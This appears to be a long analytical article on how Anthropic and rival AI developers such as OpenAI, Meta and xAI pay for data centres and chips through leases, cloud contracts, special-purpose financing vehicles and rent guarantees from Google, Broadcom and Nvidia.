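Anthropic could also hire specialists without renting from them. Developers sometimes build for a customer that buys the finished property, and Anthropic could recruit its own team to manage contractors. That would take time and divert senior staff to substations and planning permission. For a company that has grown as fast as Anthropic, the delay and distraction may matter more than the landlord's margin, although nobody outside the company can measure them.

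### Does renting help with uncertain demand?

Amodei said at the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue the compute will bring in. It may lose customers to competitors if it orders too little, or not earn enough to pay for the compute if it orders too much. EconoTimes reports that the company therefore plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, which it expects to exceed about nine times in ten.

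Such cautious planning makes shortages likely. According to Global Data Center Hub, the filing describes Anthropic as having "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and having underestimated its needs in the past. Anthropic probably bought some of its expensive short-term compute in the third quarter because of this caution.

A 20-year lease does little to solve this problem. If Anthropic stopped needing the invented building after ten years, it would still owe rent with a present value of $632m at a 7% discount rate. It could sublet the building if the lease allowed, much as an owner could sell or let it. Renting does spare Anthropic the risk that the building will be worth little when the lease ends, but that depends on the property market in the 2040s, and Anthropic's greatest uncertainty is its own growth in the next few years.

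The partnership could give Anthropic more flexibility than a single lease. If Anthropic can decide site by site whether to sign, Theseus can look for land and permits now while Anthropic waits to see how demand develops. That would be an advantage over buying the land, but whether Anthropic has that choice isn't public.

### Did Anthropic want to look less indebted?

*Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, suggests that AI companies want data centre costs off their balance sheets so that investors see little future debt when the companies list on the stock market. This is somewhat plausible because a building loan would have counted as debt immediately, while a lease on an unfinished building does not.

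However, Anthropic's prospectus disclosed about $900bn of commitments, and reporters wrote about them at length, so any investor who read the news knew the balance sheet was incomplete. The motive would also have mostly disappeared once the shares were on sale, so it can't explain why Anthropic would keep renting for decades.

### The case for owning

If Anthropic owned the data centres, it would keep the landlord's profit. That profit is small in the invented example because the rent is unrealistically low, but it looks much larger at Hawesville. On the earlier estimates, Anthropic's rent there, after running costs and discounted at 7%, is worth about $8bn, compared with the $6bn that TeraWulf plans to raise.

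If the campus is still worth two thirds of its cost after 20 years, that residual value is worth about $1bn today. Owning would then cost $5bn, or $3bn less than renting, for a campus of only 401 MW. Owning and renting would cost the same only at a discount rate of nearly 12%. All of these figures depend on estimates of how the rent rises and what the campus will be worth, but the landlord's profit would be trivial only if Anthropic were paying much less than estimated.

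Anthropic could not have saved the whole $3bn by owning the data centres. Part of it pays for the land and power TeraWulf had ready when Anthropic wanted them, and another seller would have charged for those too. A delay could easily have cancelled the rest. At Cape Fear Advisors' prices, 401 MW of compute costs about $16bn a year on short contracts and $4bn to $8bn on long ones. If Anthropic had waited an extra three to five months to build its own data centres and bought short-term compute in the meantime, the higher price would have offset the saving.

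Speed is therefore the best reason to rent while compute is scarce. If short-term compute prices fell towards long-term ones, a few months' delay would cost much less and the landlord's profit would matter more. If Theseus charges a lower rent than TeraWulf, the case for owning Theseus's buildings is weaker.

Owning data centres on a large scale uses up cash quickly, even at a big, established company. *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026) gives the example of Oracle, which builds data centres for AI developers. In the year to May 2026, Oracle spent nearly $56bn on capital projects, while its operations brought in $32bn and it borrowed $46bn. At that rate of spending, the $117bn from Anthropic's November share sales would last little more than two years.

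Anthropic could own a few data centres and rent the rest, which would teach it what buildings cost and help it negotiate rents. With over $100bn of new money, it could pay for one or two gigawatts of shells without much strain.

According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic forecasts in the filing that a growing portion of its investment in compute and infrastructure will consist of capital expenditures and other commitments, including lease obligations. Because the forecast combines purchases and leases, Anthropic could meet it while owning hardly any buildings.

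Reporters have read the plans differently. Tully expects Anthropic to buy chips in some cases and pay to equip data centres that others operate, which Tully calls highly capital-intensive. Forlini describes Anthropic as leasing the compute from its partners. Anthropic's capital expenditure will almost certainly rise either way, since the reported purchase of gas generators alone would far exceed its total for the first half of 2026. Buying the computing equipment for one gigawatt would cost nearly 60 times that total.

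## How else does Anthropic get its computing power?

Theseus has no data centres yet, so all of Anthropic's compute still comes from other companies. Some supply everything from the building to the chips, while others supply only one part, which Anthropic combines with parts from elsewhere.

### Cloud contracts

Anthropic has large long-term contracts with the cloud divisions of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. It has promised to pay each of them a minimum amount, even if it uses less.

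| | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5bn |
| Amazon | $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0bn |
| Microsoft | $44.9bn | November 2026 to mid-2033 | $6.7bn |

The minimums come from the amended filing of 2 November, and Sean calculated the averages by spreading each minimum evenly over its contract. Anthropic can end a contract early only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach, according to Zinner. It can also drop any capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered.

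Anthropic's minimum commitments to the three clouds average about $34bn a year in total. Its compute cost $9.9bn in the third quarter of 2026, of which $5.0bn was short-term. The rest, spent on longer contracts, came to less than $20bn a year. Unless some of the short-term capacity counts towards the minimums, Anthropic will have to use the three clouds much more than it does now to avoid paying for idle machines.

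Smaller providers depend on Anthropic far more than the big clouds do. Anthropic has committed about $11.6bn to Akamai over seven years. Cape Fear Advisors puts the commitment in a typical year of the contract at 39% of Akamai's revenue. A year's commitment to Nscale, another provider, is about 23 times Nscale's revenue. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Google is worth about 4% of the revenue of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

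A contract in Norway may rely on a bank for credit support. *Anthropic's $965B IPO Path Runs Through Seven Compute Corridors Across Three Continents* (Park, 2026) describes a six-year, $10bn deal, supported by a $1.3bn letter of credit from J.P. Morgan, for 133 MW from Volta Infra, which was then seven months old. The price works out to $12.5bn per gigawatt a year, which is normal for a long contract. But Reuters could not confirm that Anthropic was the customer, and Anthropic declined to comment.

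### SpaceX

In May 2026, SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25bn a month until May 2029 for capacity at two groups of data centres, Colossus and Colossus II. Three years at that rate would cost $45bn. Either company could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

By October, further deals had raised the maximum to $120.5bn. According to Zinner's account of the filing, the cost will be about $3.1bn a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December. SpaceX owns the Nvidia chips.

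Anthropic could end up paying much less. If it gave notice on each contract as soon as the initial period ended, in January or March 2027, it would pay until April or June. Its bill from December onwards would then be at most about $22bn.

This flexibility is probably expensive. At $1.25bn a month, the original SpaceX contract would have cost $3.75bn in the third quarter, so it may account for most of the $5.0bn Anthropic spent on short-term compute. SpaceX can also cancel on 90 days' notice, so the capacity is useful in a shortage but risky to rely on for years.

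### The Fluidstack data centres

Under the $50bn plan that Anthropic announced with Fluidstack in November 2025, different companies own the buildings and the chips. At each site a developer's project company builds the data centre and leases it to Fluidstack, which sublets it to Anthropic. Epoch AI identified five sites:

| Site | Developer | Power for computers | Project debt | Debt per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
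| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20bn | $8.5m |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73bn | $8.4m |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30bn | $7.7m |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25bn | $13.3m |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.70bn | $13.3m |

The debt per megawatt is more than 50% higher at River Bend and Meridian Arc than at the other three sites. Those two sites may cost more to build, or their lenders may be covering a larger share of the cost.

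Fluidstack's lease at Lake Mariner lasts ten years, with two options to extend it by five years each. The terms between Fluidstack and Anthropic are not public, so Anthropic may have committed to a shorter or longer term than Fluidstack has.

Google provides credit support for Fluidstack's rent. If Fluidstack stops paying at Lake Mariner, Google can pay the missing rent and take over the lease, or pay a termination fee that goes towards the project's debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares.

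The support doesn't always cover the whole rent. In September 2025 Google guaranteed only $1.4bn of a ten-year, $3bn agreement between Fluidstack and Cipher, according to Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025). Google also got the right to buy 5.4% of Cipher.

### How investors bought $35bn of chips for Anthropic

Other investors are paying for the chips. In June 2026 Broadcom, which develops TPUs with Google, announced a programme with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to finance AI chips. The first deal, for $35bn (Apollo, 2026), covers more than 1 GW of compute, which Anthropic will install at Fluidstack's sites.

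The deal depends on Anthropic's promise to lease the TPU systems for five years. According to Quartz (2026), a unit of Apollo set up the special-purpose vehicle that buys the systems with debt and equity and owns them.

The vehicle borrows $34.5bn by selling three classes of notes, which are a form of bond:

| Class | Amount | Yearly interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
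| A1 | $6bn | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24bn | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5bn | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Investors provide the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the racks arrive. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24bn by summer 2027. Paying in stages protects the investors, because the vehicle never owes much more than what its equipment cost.

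Anthropic's rent pays the interest on the notes and gradually repays them. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for someone to buy the racks. The proceeds go first to the holders of A1 and A2 notes, and Broadcom makes up any shortfall on those two classes, up to a reported $29bn.

Suppose Anthropic defaults when the vehicle still owes $20bn on the A notes and $4.5bn on the B notes. If the racks sell for $12bn, Broadcom pays the A investors the remaining $8bn and the B investors get nothing from the sale. If the racks sell for $22bn, the sale repays the A investors in full and leaves $2bn for the B investors.

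The A2 notes pay 2.75 percentage points less interest than the B notes. On $24bn, that saves up to $660m a year, some of which presumably reaches Anthropic through lower rent. Epoch AI points out that Broadcom's guarantee explains only part of the difference, since A2 investors would be repaid first even without it.

#### Broadcom or Google?

Press reports disagree about who guarantees this debt. Business Standard said Google backed it, while The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, named Broadcom as the guarantor.

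Broadcom guarantees the chip debt. Cape Fear Advisors traced the $29bn guarantee to Broadcom's regulatory filing, which refers to Anthropic only as "a customer". Google guarantees rent on the buildings. The two guarantees are easy to confuse because Google designs the chips and both guarantees concern the same sites. Google's rent guarantee also helps the chip investors indirectly, since the racks are worth little without a building that can power and cool them.

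Park reports preliminary plans for a second vehicle, structured the same way, with another $36bn of debt, which would bring the total to $71bn. However, Augment put the first deal at roughly $36bn in June, shortly before the sponsors announced it, so Park may have counted one deal twice.

### Google's $44bn of rent guarantees

Google has given similar support to many data centre landlords. Dina (2026) reported in July, in *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*, that Google had agreed to cover up to $44bn of lease payments on buildings it doesn't own, up from $6.5bn in September 2025.

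The $44bn is the most Google might have to pay under the guarantees, and it has lent none of this money. Alphabet's accounts valued the guarantees at $815m, about 2% of the maximum, according to 张's Chinese financial news report, *谷歌表外担保规模9个月涨6倍至438亿美元，用“财务兜底”换TPU芯片订单*.

Alphabet bases the $815m on its estimates of how likely the tenants are to default, when they might default and how much it could recover. It doesn't publish the probability. If it expected to lose only a quarter of the guaranteed amount after a default, because it could use the halls itself, the $815m would imply roughly a 7% chance of default.

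Google offers the guarantees to sell more TPUs. 张 cites people familiar with Google's decisions who say it expects chip revenue to far exceed what the guarantees could cost. The guarantees covered about ten projects totalling 2.4 GW, and none had taken effect by early August because the projects were unfinished. When Google's executives assess a guarantee, they look beyond Fluidstack and consider whether the company that will use the chips might fail.

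Google's data centre guarantees totalled $48.0bn by 30 September, and it had promised another $27.7bn, according to Alphabet's quarterly report (Sean, 2026, *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B*). TeraWulf had signed Anthropic's $19bn Hawesville lease in July with Google's support, but the total rose by only about $4bn that quarter. Google may have counted most of the Hawesville guarantee in the $27.7bn, or the guarantee may cover much less than the full rent.

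### Leases that Anthropic signs itself

Anthropic's 20-year lease of 401 MW at Hawesville is directly with TeraWulf, without Fluidstack in between.

Google is also backing four Anthropic leases in Texas and contracts to buy power from a 1.6 GW gas plant on the site. The project is raising a temporary $14bn bridge loan, which it will later have to replace. Quartz (2026) reports that Google limited its support to the minimum the lenders required and expects to receive about 20% of the project in return. Google could therefore become a part-owner of buildings that Anthropic rents.

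Riot Platforms' 20-year lease at Rockdale would add another 191 MW if the unnamed tenant is Anthropic. The rent is similar to Hawesville's, but this is weak evidence that the tenant is Anthropic, because any AI developer looking for a large building in the summer of 2026 would have faced similar prices.

### Anthropic Direct

Much of what Anthropic does with Fluidstack already fits the Anthropic Direct approach of leasing accelerators itself and leaving the buildings to others.

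The largest known contract connected with Anthropic Direct is a five-year lease with $125.2bn of payments. A Reuters report, published by KSL as *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, describes it as a lease of TPU capacity, so the payments are for chips and Anthropic must pay for the buildings separately. Forlini describes the lease alongside the partners that will find land and run the buildings, which could give the impression that the rent covers the buildings too.

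Forlini dates the first Anthropic Direct commitments to around 30 September 2026. The chip lease is probably older than that. Broadcom agreed on 31 March to finance an equipment lease, and Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April. If that equipment lease is the chip lease, its $125.2bn is part of the $321.4bn of leases that Anthropic had signed by the end of June, and most of the $245bn of obligations added later must come from other contracts.

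Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, puts Broadcom equipment leases at $161.2bn rather than $125.2bn. The $36bn difference is close to the cost of the chips in the first vehicle, so Rijo's figure may include that lease as well.

Forlini reports that the $125.2bn excludes interest. If that sum is roughly the price of the equipment, it would pay for about 3.6 GW at the first vehicle's cost per gigawatt, or 4.5 GW at Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $28bn per gigawatt. The five Fluidstack sites have only 1.43 GW of power for computers, and the first vehicle's chips will use most of it. Anthropic will need buildings with several more gigawatts of power, unless Google or another provider houses some of the chips.

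#### Broadcom's $42bn

Broadcom will accept up to $42bn in notes in place of rent, about a third of the $125.2bn. Under the contract that Rijo examined, Anthropic can't draw any of this in cash, so headlines about Broadcom "lending" it the money are slightly misleading.

The notes can also turn into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing. Anthropic said in the filing that it didn't expect to issue any before its stock market listing.

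This support could help Anthropic through a period of slow growth, but it might not help if Anthropic had already missed payments. According to KSL, some defaults could make a large part of the rent due immediately and restrict Anthropic's use of the notes to pay it.

### Suppliers that are also rivals and shareholders

Anthropic wants to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft because they also develop AI. According to Forlini, Anthropic has warned that the three companies could put their own need for compute first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. They also sell Claude to their cloud customers, and Rijo found that Anthropic pays them fees on nearly half of its sales.

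All three own shares in Anthropic. Amazon has agreed to hold no more than 12% and Google no more than 14.99%, though each can waive its own limit. The class of shares held mainly by Anthropic's business partners has no votes except where the law requires them, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). These companies' influence therefore comes mostly from supplying compute and money.

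Amazon agreed to provide up to $15bn more, in steps of $5bn, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under their contracts. If Anthropic moved a lot of work away from Amazon, it might lose financing as well as capacity. Google agreed in March to provide up to $20bn on request until December 2030, subject to revenue targets and other conditions, although any shares it buys at the time of the listing reduce that sum.

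Shareholdings also give suppliers a reason to want Anthropic to do well. Amazon valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7bn on 30 September, more than twice the $110bn that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon would risk a large loss if it withheld compute to help its own AI models.

Anthropic Direct reduces the cloud companies' control over the data centres where Claude runs. It does less to reduce Anthropic's dependence on Google, which designs the TPUs and guarantees much of the rent. It also makes Broadcom much more important as a lessor of equipment and a source of finance. Anthropic warns that Broadcom's role creates potential conflicts of interest, and that Broadcom's pricing and hardware decisions could limit Anthropic's access to compute.

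Anthropic's best protection is probably its ability to use chips from several designers. Its software distributes work among Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators, so it can buy from whichever supplier has capacity. But this flexibility helps more with new purchases than with the TPUs it has already agreed to lease for five years.

### What Theseus adds

| Arrangement | Who owns the building | Who owns the chips | How long Anthropic is bound | Credit support |
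|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company or its supplier | Until 2033 or 2036 | None disclosed |
| SpaceX | SpaceX | SpaceX | Until early 2027, then 90 days' notice | None disclosed |
| Fluidstack sites | Developers' project companies | Mainly the first TPU vehicle | Building term not public; chips five years | Google for the building rent, Broadcom for most of the chip debt |
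| Hawesville | TeraWulf | Not disclosed | 20 years | Google, until Anthropic has a strong rating |
| Texas site with gas plant | A project company, with about 20% expected to go to Google | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Google |
| $125.2bn chip lease | Various landlords | Broadcom or a financing vehicle | Five years | Broadcom accepts notes for up to $42bn |
| Theseus | Mainly Macquarie's funds and GIC | Probably not Theseus | "Long-term" | None disclosed |

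Anthropic already had landlords, long leases and outside money before it announced Theseus, but Theseus is its first landlord whose announced purpose is to build for Anthropic at one site after another. TeraWulf can offer its next site to whichever AI developer pays most, and each Fluidstack site has its own developer, loan and timetable. If Theseus works as planned, Anthropic can reuse building designs and lease terms instead of negotiating each project from scratch.

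Theseus's owners are also more independent of Anthropic's rivals. Macquarie and GIC don't sell chips or compete with Claude, so they have no obvious reason to favour one type of chip. Google supports landlords because it wants to sell TPUs, so it would have less reason to guarantee a building full of Nvidia or Amazon chips. GIC owns Anthropic shares, but that gives it an interest in Anthropic's success.

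Macquarie's funds and GIC have more money for a long programme than most of the former bitcoin miners that now build for AI developers. They can put equity into several sites at once and may be able to wait longer for a return. But Theseus will probably still borrow most of the cost of each building, and its lenders will want to know what happens if Anthropic can't pay.

Theseus's lenders might also ask Google for a guarantee. Anthropic would then have a new landlord but still depend on a rival's credit, and Google might want a share of the project in return. If Theseus could borrow against Anthropic's lease alone, Anthropic could expand without Google's help. That would be easier once Anthropic has an investment-grade rating, and the first Theseus buildings may not need long-term loans until then.

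## How do other frontier AI developers pay for data centres?

Anthropic's main competitors pay for their buildings and chips in different ways. OpenAI rents nearly everything. Meta will rent its largest campus from a venture in which it has a 20% stake. xAI, which has been part of SpaceX since February 2026, owns its buildings and leases some of its chips. Google, Microsoft and Amazon own much of what they use, but they are also signing very large leases.

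### OpenAI and the Abilene site

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced a $500bn building programme called Stargate in January 2025. Its partners were Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing, and SoftBank, a Japanese investment group. The first site was at Abilene in west Texas. Siegler pointed out that the Stargate venture wasn't financing the site, although companies connected with Stargate were involved at almost every level.

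Crusoe, a data centre developer, is building the campus. It owns the project together with funds managed by Blue Owl, an American investment firm, and Primary Digital Infrastructure, which invests in data centres. Crusoe began work on the first two buildings in June 2024 and on the other six in March 2025 (Crusoe, 2025).

The owners raised the money in two stages. Kirkland & Ellis, the law firm that advised Blue Owl, gives the size of the first in *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing for Development* (2025). The Decoder reports that the second raised $11.6bn, and CoStar reports on the construction loan included in that sum.

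| | First phase | Second phase | Whole campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Power | 206 MW | About 1 GW | 1.2 GW |
| Total funding | $3.4bn | $11.6bn | $15bn |
| Construction loans | $2.3bn | $7.1bn | $9.4bn |
| Loans as a share of funding | 68% | 61% | 63% |

The Abilene campus costs $12.5m per megawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $13m for a shell. Lenders led by JPMorgan put up a smaller share of the cost than TeraWulf wants to borrow for Anthropic's campus at Hawesville, so Abilene's owners have more of their own money at risk.

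Oracle rents the whole site from the owners on a 15-year lease. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl on $15 Billion Data Center Development* (2025), which announced the second phase, called the tenant a "Fortune 100 hyperscaler" and didn't mention OpenAI. The lenders were relying on Oracle's credit. OpenAI was making losses, and a bank would have been much less willing to lend $9.4bn against OpenAI's promise to pay rent until about 2040.

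Oracle also pays for the Nvidia chips, and OpenAI pays Oracle to use them. Each building can hold up to 50,000 chips, or 400,000 in all. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, computing equipment for 1.2 GW costs about $34bn, more than twice as much as the buildings. OpenAI therefore gets the use of a data centre worth nearly $50bn without buying any of it, but its payments must cover the rent, the chips and Oracle's profit.

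At the Fluidstack sites that Anthropic uses, several companies share the work that Oracle does alone at Abilene. Oracle's arrangement is simpler, but it puts a lot of debt on one company.

By the autumn of 2026 investors doubted that Oracle could afford to carry out its OpenAI contract. *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Oracle raised $20bn in November, about half by selling shares and half by borrowing, and that the Abilene campus was nearly complete. Oracle then said it had all the money it needed for the contract. Part of this money is vendor financing, or credit from the companies that sell Oracle equipment. Oracle says delivery doesn't depend on any further talks with those suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026).

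Oracle said its OpenAI contract was fully funded and dismissed in advance any media reports to the contrary as "incorrect and wrong" (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). But the statement concerns only whether Oracle can deliver the compute, not whether OpenAI can pay for it over the life of the contract.

### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI originally hoped to own data centres, which would have made it less dependent on cloud companies. Lenders wouldn't finance such large construction projects for a company that had yet to make a profit, according to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Abandons Own Data Center Plans, Reshuffles Stargate Leadership as Financing Falters*, which summarises a report in The Information. OpenAI now prefers long leases from other companies and uses "Stargate" to refer to its infrastructure deals in general, according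 to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. OpenAI never owned Abilene, so this is mainly a change to its plans.

In a Texas project with SoftBank, OpenAI decides which chips to use and how to connect them but owns neither the land nor the building, Tom's Hardware reports. Anthropic would have much the same control over the computers at a Theseus site if it leased only the shell.

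Renting also let OpenAI drop a planned expansion of the Abilene campus. It and Oracle ended the plan in March 2026, after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs (Bloomberg, *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center*, 2026). Meta considered taking the space. Before the end of the month, Microsoft had taken it instead (O'Brien, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*, 2026), and Crusoe had announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft.

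Crusoe found another customer quickly, which is somewhat encouraging for landlords such as Theseus. But compute was scarce in March 2026, and Microsoft could still influence the design of the buildings because they didn't exist yet. A landlord with ten-year-old halls in a weak market would find it harder to replace a customer.

#### The Ohio lease

On 17 August 2026, a week after Anthropic announced Theseus, OpenAI announced a very similar lease. SB Energy, a developer backed by SoftBank, will build, own and operate a campus called PORTS-Pike on and around the site of a former uranium plant in Ohio. OpenAI will lease about 8 GW of power for computers for 20 years. The first 800 MW should open in 2028, and construction should last until 2032. OpenAI will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available, and plans to pay with its revenue and money from investors (OpenAI, 2026).

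SB Energy would need to raise about $140bn, excluding the cost of chips. At $13bn per gigawatt, 8 GW of shells would cost $104bn. Gas-fired power would add $33bn and transmission lines $4.2bn, according to *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). People familiar with the plans said the equity might come from SoftBank and a stock market listing of SB Energy, and the debt from project loans and perhaps bonds (RTHK, 2026).

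Nvidia is helping SB Energy to borrow by promising credit support for the first 4.25 GW, capped at $105bn, and may extend it to the rest. The support consists of several residual value guarantees, in which Nvidia promises that the leases will be worth at least a certain amount. The guarantees take effect if OpenAI becomes insolvent and defaults, or fails to make required payments. Nvidia can then take over a lease, or help to find a new tenant or sell the property, and it makes up any shortfall.

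Suppose Nvidia has guaranteed a minimum of $20bn for a group of buildings. If OpenAI stopped paying rent and SB Energy recovered $14bn through a replacement lease, Nvidia would pay SB Energy the remaining $6bn. Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* explains that OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia, but OpenAI may not have $6bn if it has just failed to pay its rent.

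The cap is $24.7bn per gigawatt, close to the present value of 20 years' rent at the level estimated for Hawesville (about $24bn per gigawatt). The Ohio rent may well be higher, because it may have to pay for new power stations, and Nvidia has said that the guarantee covers only part of OpenAI's lease and power payments. Even so, the guarantee is clearly large enough to change how a lender sees the project.

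In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia is also investing $1.5bn in SB Energy, whose existing shareholders include SoftBank and OpenAI (NVIDIA, 2026). OpenAI therefore owns part of its landlord, whereas GIC, one of the Theseus landlords, is a shareholder in Anthropic.

Some investors dislike a chip maker supporting the customers who will use its chips, since this can make demand look stronger than it is. On reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250bn, its shares fell by about 4.5% during the day, according to Fortune (2026). The final cap was $105bn.

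The project may not reach 8 GW. OpenAI says development depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. The developer is so far seeking approval for only about 2 GW of the planned 9.2 GW of gas generation. According to *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the power plants were still waiting for a government funding agreement in early December 2026.

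### Meta's Hyperion venture

Meta could afford to build its own data centres and has built many, but it chose to bring in outside owners for Hyperion, a 2,250-acre campus in Louisiana. In October 2025 it formed a joint venture in which funds managed by Blue Owl hold 80% and Meta holds 20%.

The venture expects to spend about $27bn on buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. This is the total development cost, not the amount of debt. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Blue Owl Confirm JV for Hyperion Data Center* (2025), the partners promised to pay in proportion to their shares, which comes to about $21.6bn for Blue Owl's funds and $5.4bn for Meta. The $27bn doesn't appear to include chips, so Meta presumably has to pay for those separately.

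Verdict reports that Blue Owl contributed about $7bn in cash at the start, and that the venture made a single payment of $3bn to Meta. Construction was already well under way, so the $3bn probably repaid some of what Meta had spent. Much of the money Blue Owl raised is debt, which the bond investor PIMCO and others bought (Bisnow's *Meta Pushes Its Largest Data Center Project Off Its Books*).

#### A short lease with a long guarantee

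Meta will rent the whole campus when it is finished, but its leases last only four years, with options to extend them. A four-year lease alone would be poor security for a building loan, so Meta gave the venture a residual value guarantee that covers the first 16 years of operation. If Meta ends a lease or doesn't renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it will make a capped payment that depends on what the campus is worth at the time.

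The invented 100 MW building shows why lenders might accept this. The landlord borrowed $900m at 6% over 20 years, and after four years it would still owe about $793m. Suppose the tenant leaves then and the building is worth only $700m. Without a guarantee, the lenders could lose $93m. If the tenant has guaranteed a value of $1bn, it pays the landlord the $300m difference. Together with the building's value, that clears the debt and leaves the owners $207m. Even if the payment were limited to $200m, the lenders would get all their money back and the owners would keep $107m.

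| After four years | No guarantee | Guarantee of $1bn | Same guarantee, payment limited to $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the building | $700m | $700m | $700m |
| Payment from the tenant | 0 | $300m | $200m |
| Owed to lenders | $793m | $793m | $793m |
| Left for the owners | 0 | $207m | $107m |
| Loss to lenders | $93m | 0 | 0 |

The tenant gains the flexibility to leave early, having paid $360m in rent and up to $300m under the guarantee, compared with $1.8bn of rent over a full 20-year lease. Meta can likewise leave Hyperion early if it no longer needs the campus, but it will owe the most if property values have fallen. Weak demand for AI would both lower those values and make Meta more likely to want to leave.

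The arrangement depends heavily on Meta's credit, because Meta has to be able to honour its guarantee for 16 years. Investors would probably ask more of Anthropic, which has no investment-grade rating yet, or want a company with stronger credit to back the guarantee.

#### What reaches Meta's accounts

Meta doesn't consolidate the venture, so the venture's debt stays off Meta's balance sheet, which listed its stake at $1.83bn at the end of 2025. Hudson Labs' *Off-Balance Sheet Lease SPVs and VIEs* reports that Meta also disclosed a maximum possible loss of $45.95bn through the venture. That sum is larger than the cost of the campus because it also includes Meta's lease commitments and the money it still has to contribute. Although the $45.95bn is a theoretical maximum, the gap between the two figures shows how little of Meta's exposure can be seen from the balance sheet alone.

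Meta classes the Hyperion leases as operating leases. The lease liability will cover only four years of rent unless Meta is reasonably certain to renew. That judgement matters a lot, because Meta might seem likely to renew after helping to design a vast campus for its own machines. The limit on the guarantee probably helps Meta avoid classing the leases as finance leases.

Hyperion is only part of what Meta has agreed to rent. On 30 June 2026 the company had $279bn of leases that had not yet started, up from $183bn three months earlier, according to 金融界's *Meta未来数据中心租赁承诺增至2790亿美元 环比增长53%* (2026). They cover data centres, space in shared ones and network infrastructure. These leases had never been on Meta's balance sheet, although Dina wrote that Meta had "shifted" them off it. Like Anthropic's, they will add a liability to the balance sheet as each building opens.

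The figure is already out of date, because Meta signed another $68bn of leases in July, due to start in 2027 and 2028. Sean (2026) calculated in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that Meta's total grew by 27.5% in the latest quarter, a rate that would take it to about $356bn at the end of September. Some of the buildings won't open until 2036.

Anthropic, a much smaller company than Meta, had signed even more by the end of June, $321.4bn. The two sums aren't quite comparable, because Anthropic's includes chip leases and Meta's apparently covers mostly buildings.

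### xAI and SpaceX

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, has done almost the reverse of what Anthropic plans with Theseus. It owns its main data centres, Colossus and Colossus II in the Memphis area, and has turned to outside investors for chips.

Before joining SpaceX, xAI was working on a deal for Colossus II in which Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm that has long backed Elon Musk, would raise $20bn for a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle would buy Nvidia chips and lease them to xAI, according to IBTimes UK's *Musk's Net Worth Nears $500B Again*. The lease was to be "lease-to-own", so xAI would eventually own the chips. Much of the site's electricity was to come from a joint venture with Solaris Energy, a supplier of power equipment, which planned to provide 1 GW by early 2027.

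Leasing chips normally saves a company more than twice as much capital as leasing the building, and the difference may be greater for SpaceX, which seems to build very cheaply. A draft of its stock market prospectus put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus II at $2.7m per megawatt, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. At that price, a gigawatt of buildings would cost $2.7bn, about a tenth as much as the equipment inside them, so SpaceX would gain little by leasing the buildings instead.

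SpaceX deleted the figure from later versions. Morningstar compares it with the $1.25bn a month that Anthropic pays SpaceX for compute, and concludes that SpaceX could earn back its investment in under a month. But $2.7m per megawatt almost certainly excludes the chips, and SpaceX would need much longer than a month to earn back their cost.

SpaceX has since arranged a far larger lease. According to Cape Fear Advisors, it covers up to $51.3bn of chips, and SpaceX must first put in 15% in cash. If that percentage applies to the whole amount, SpaceX will contribute about $7.7bn and take the first losses if the chips lose value quickly. No other company guarantees the payments. Comparable equipment loans last 4.5 to 4.75 years, roughly as long as the chips are likely to stay useful.

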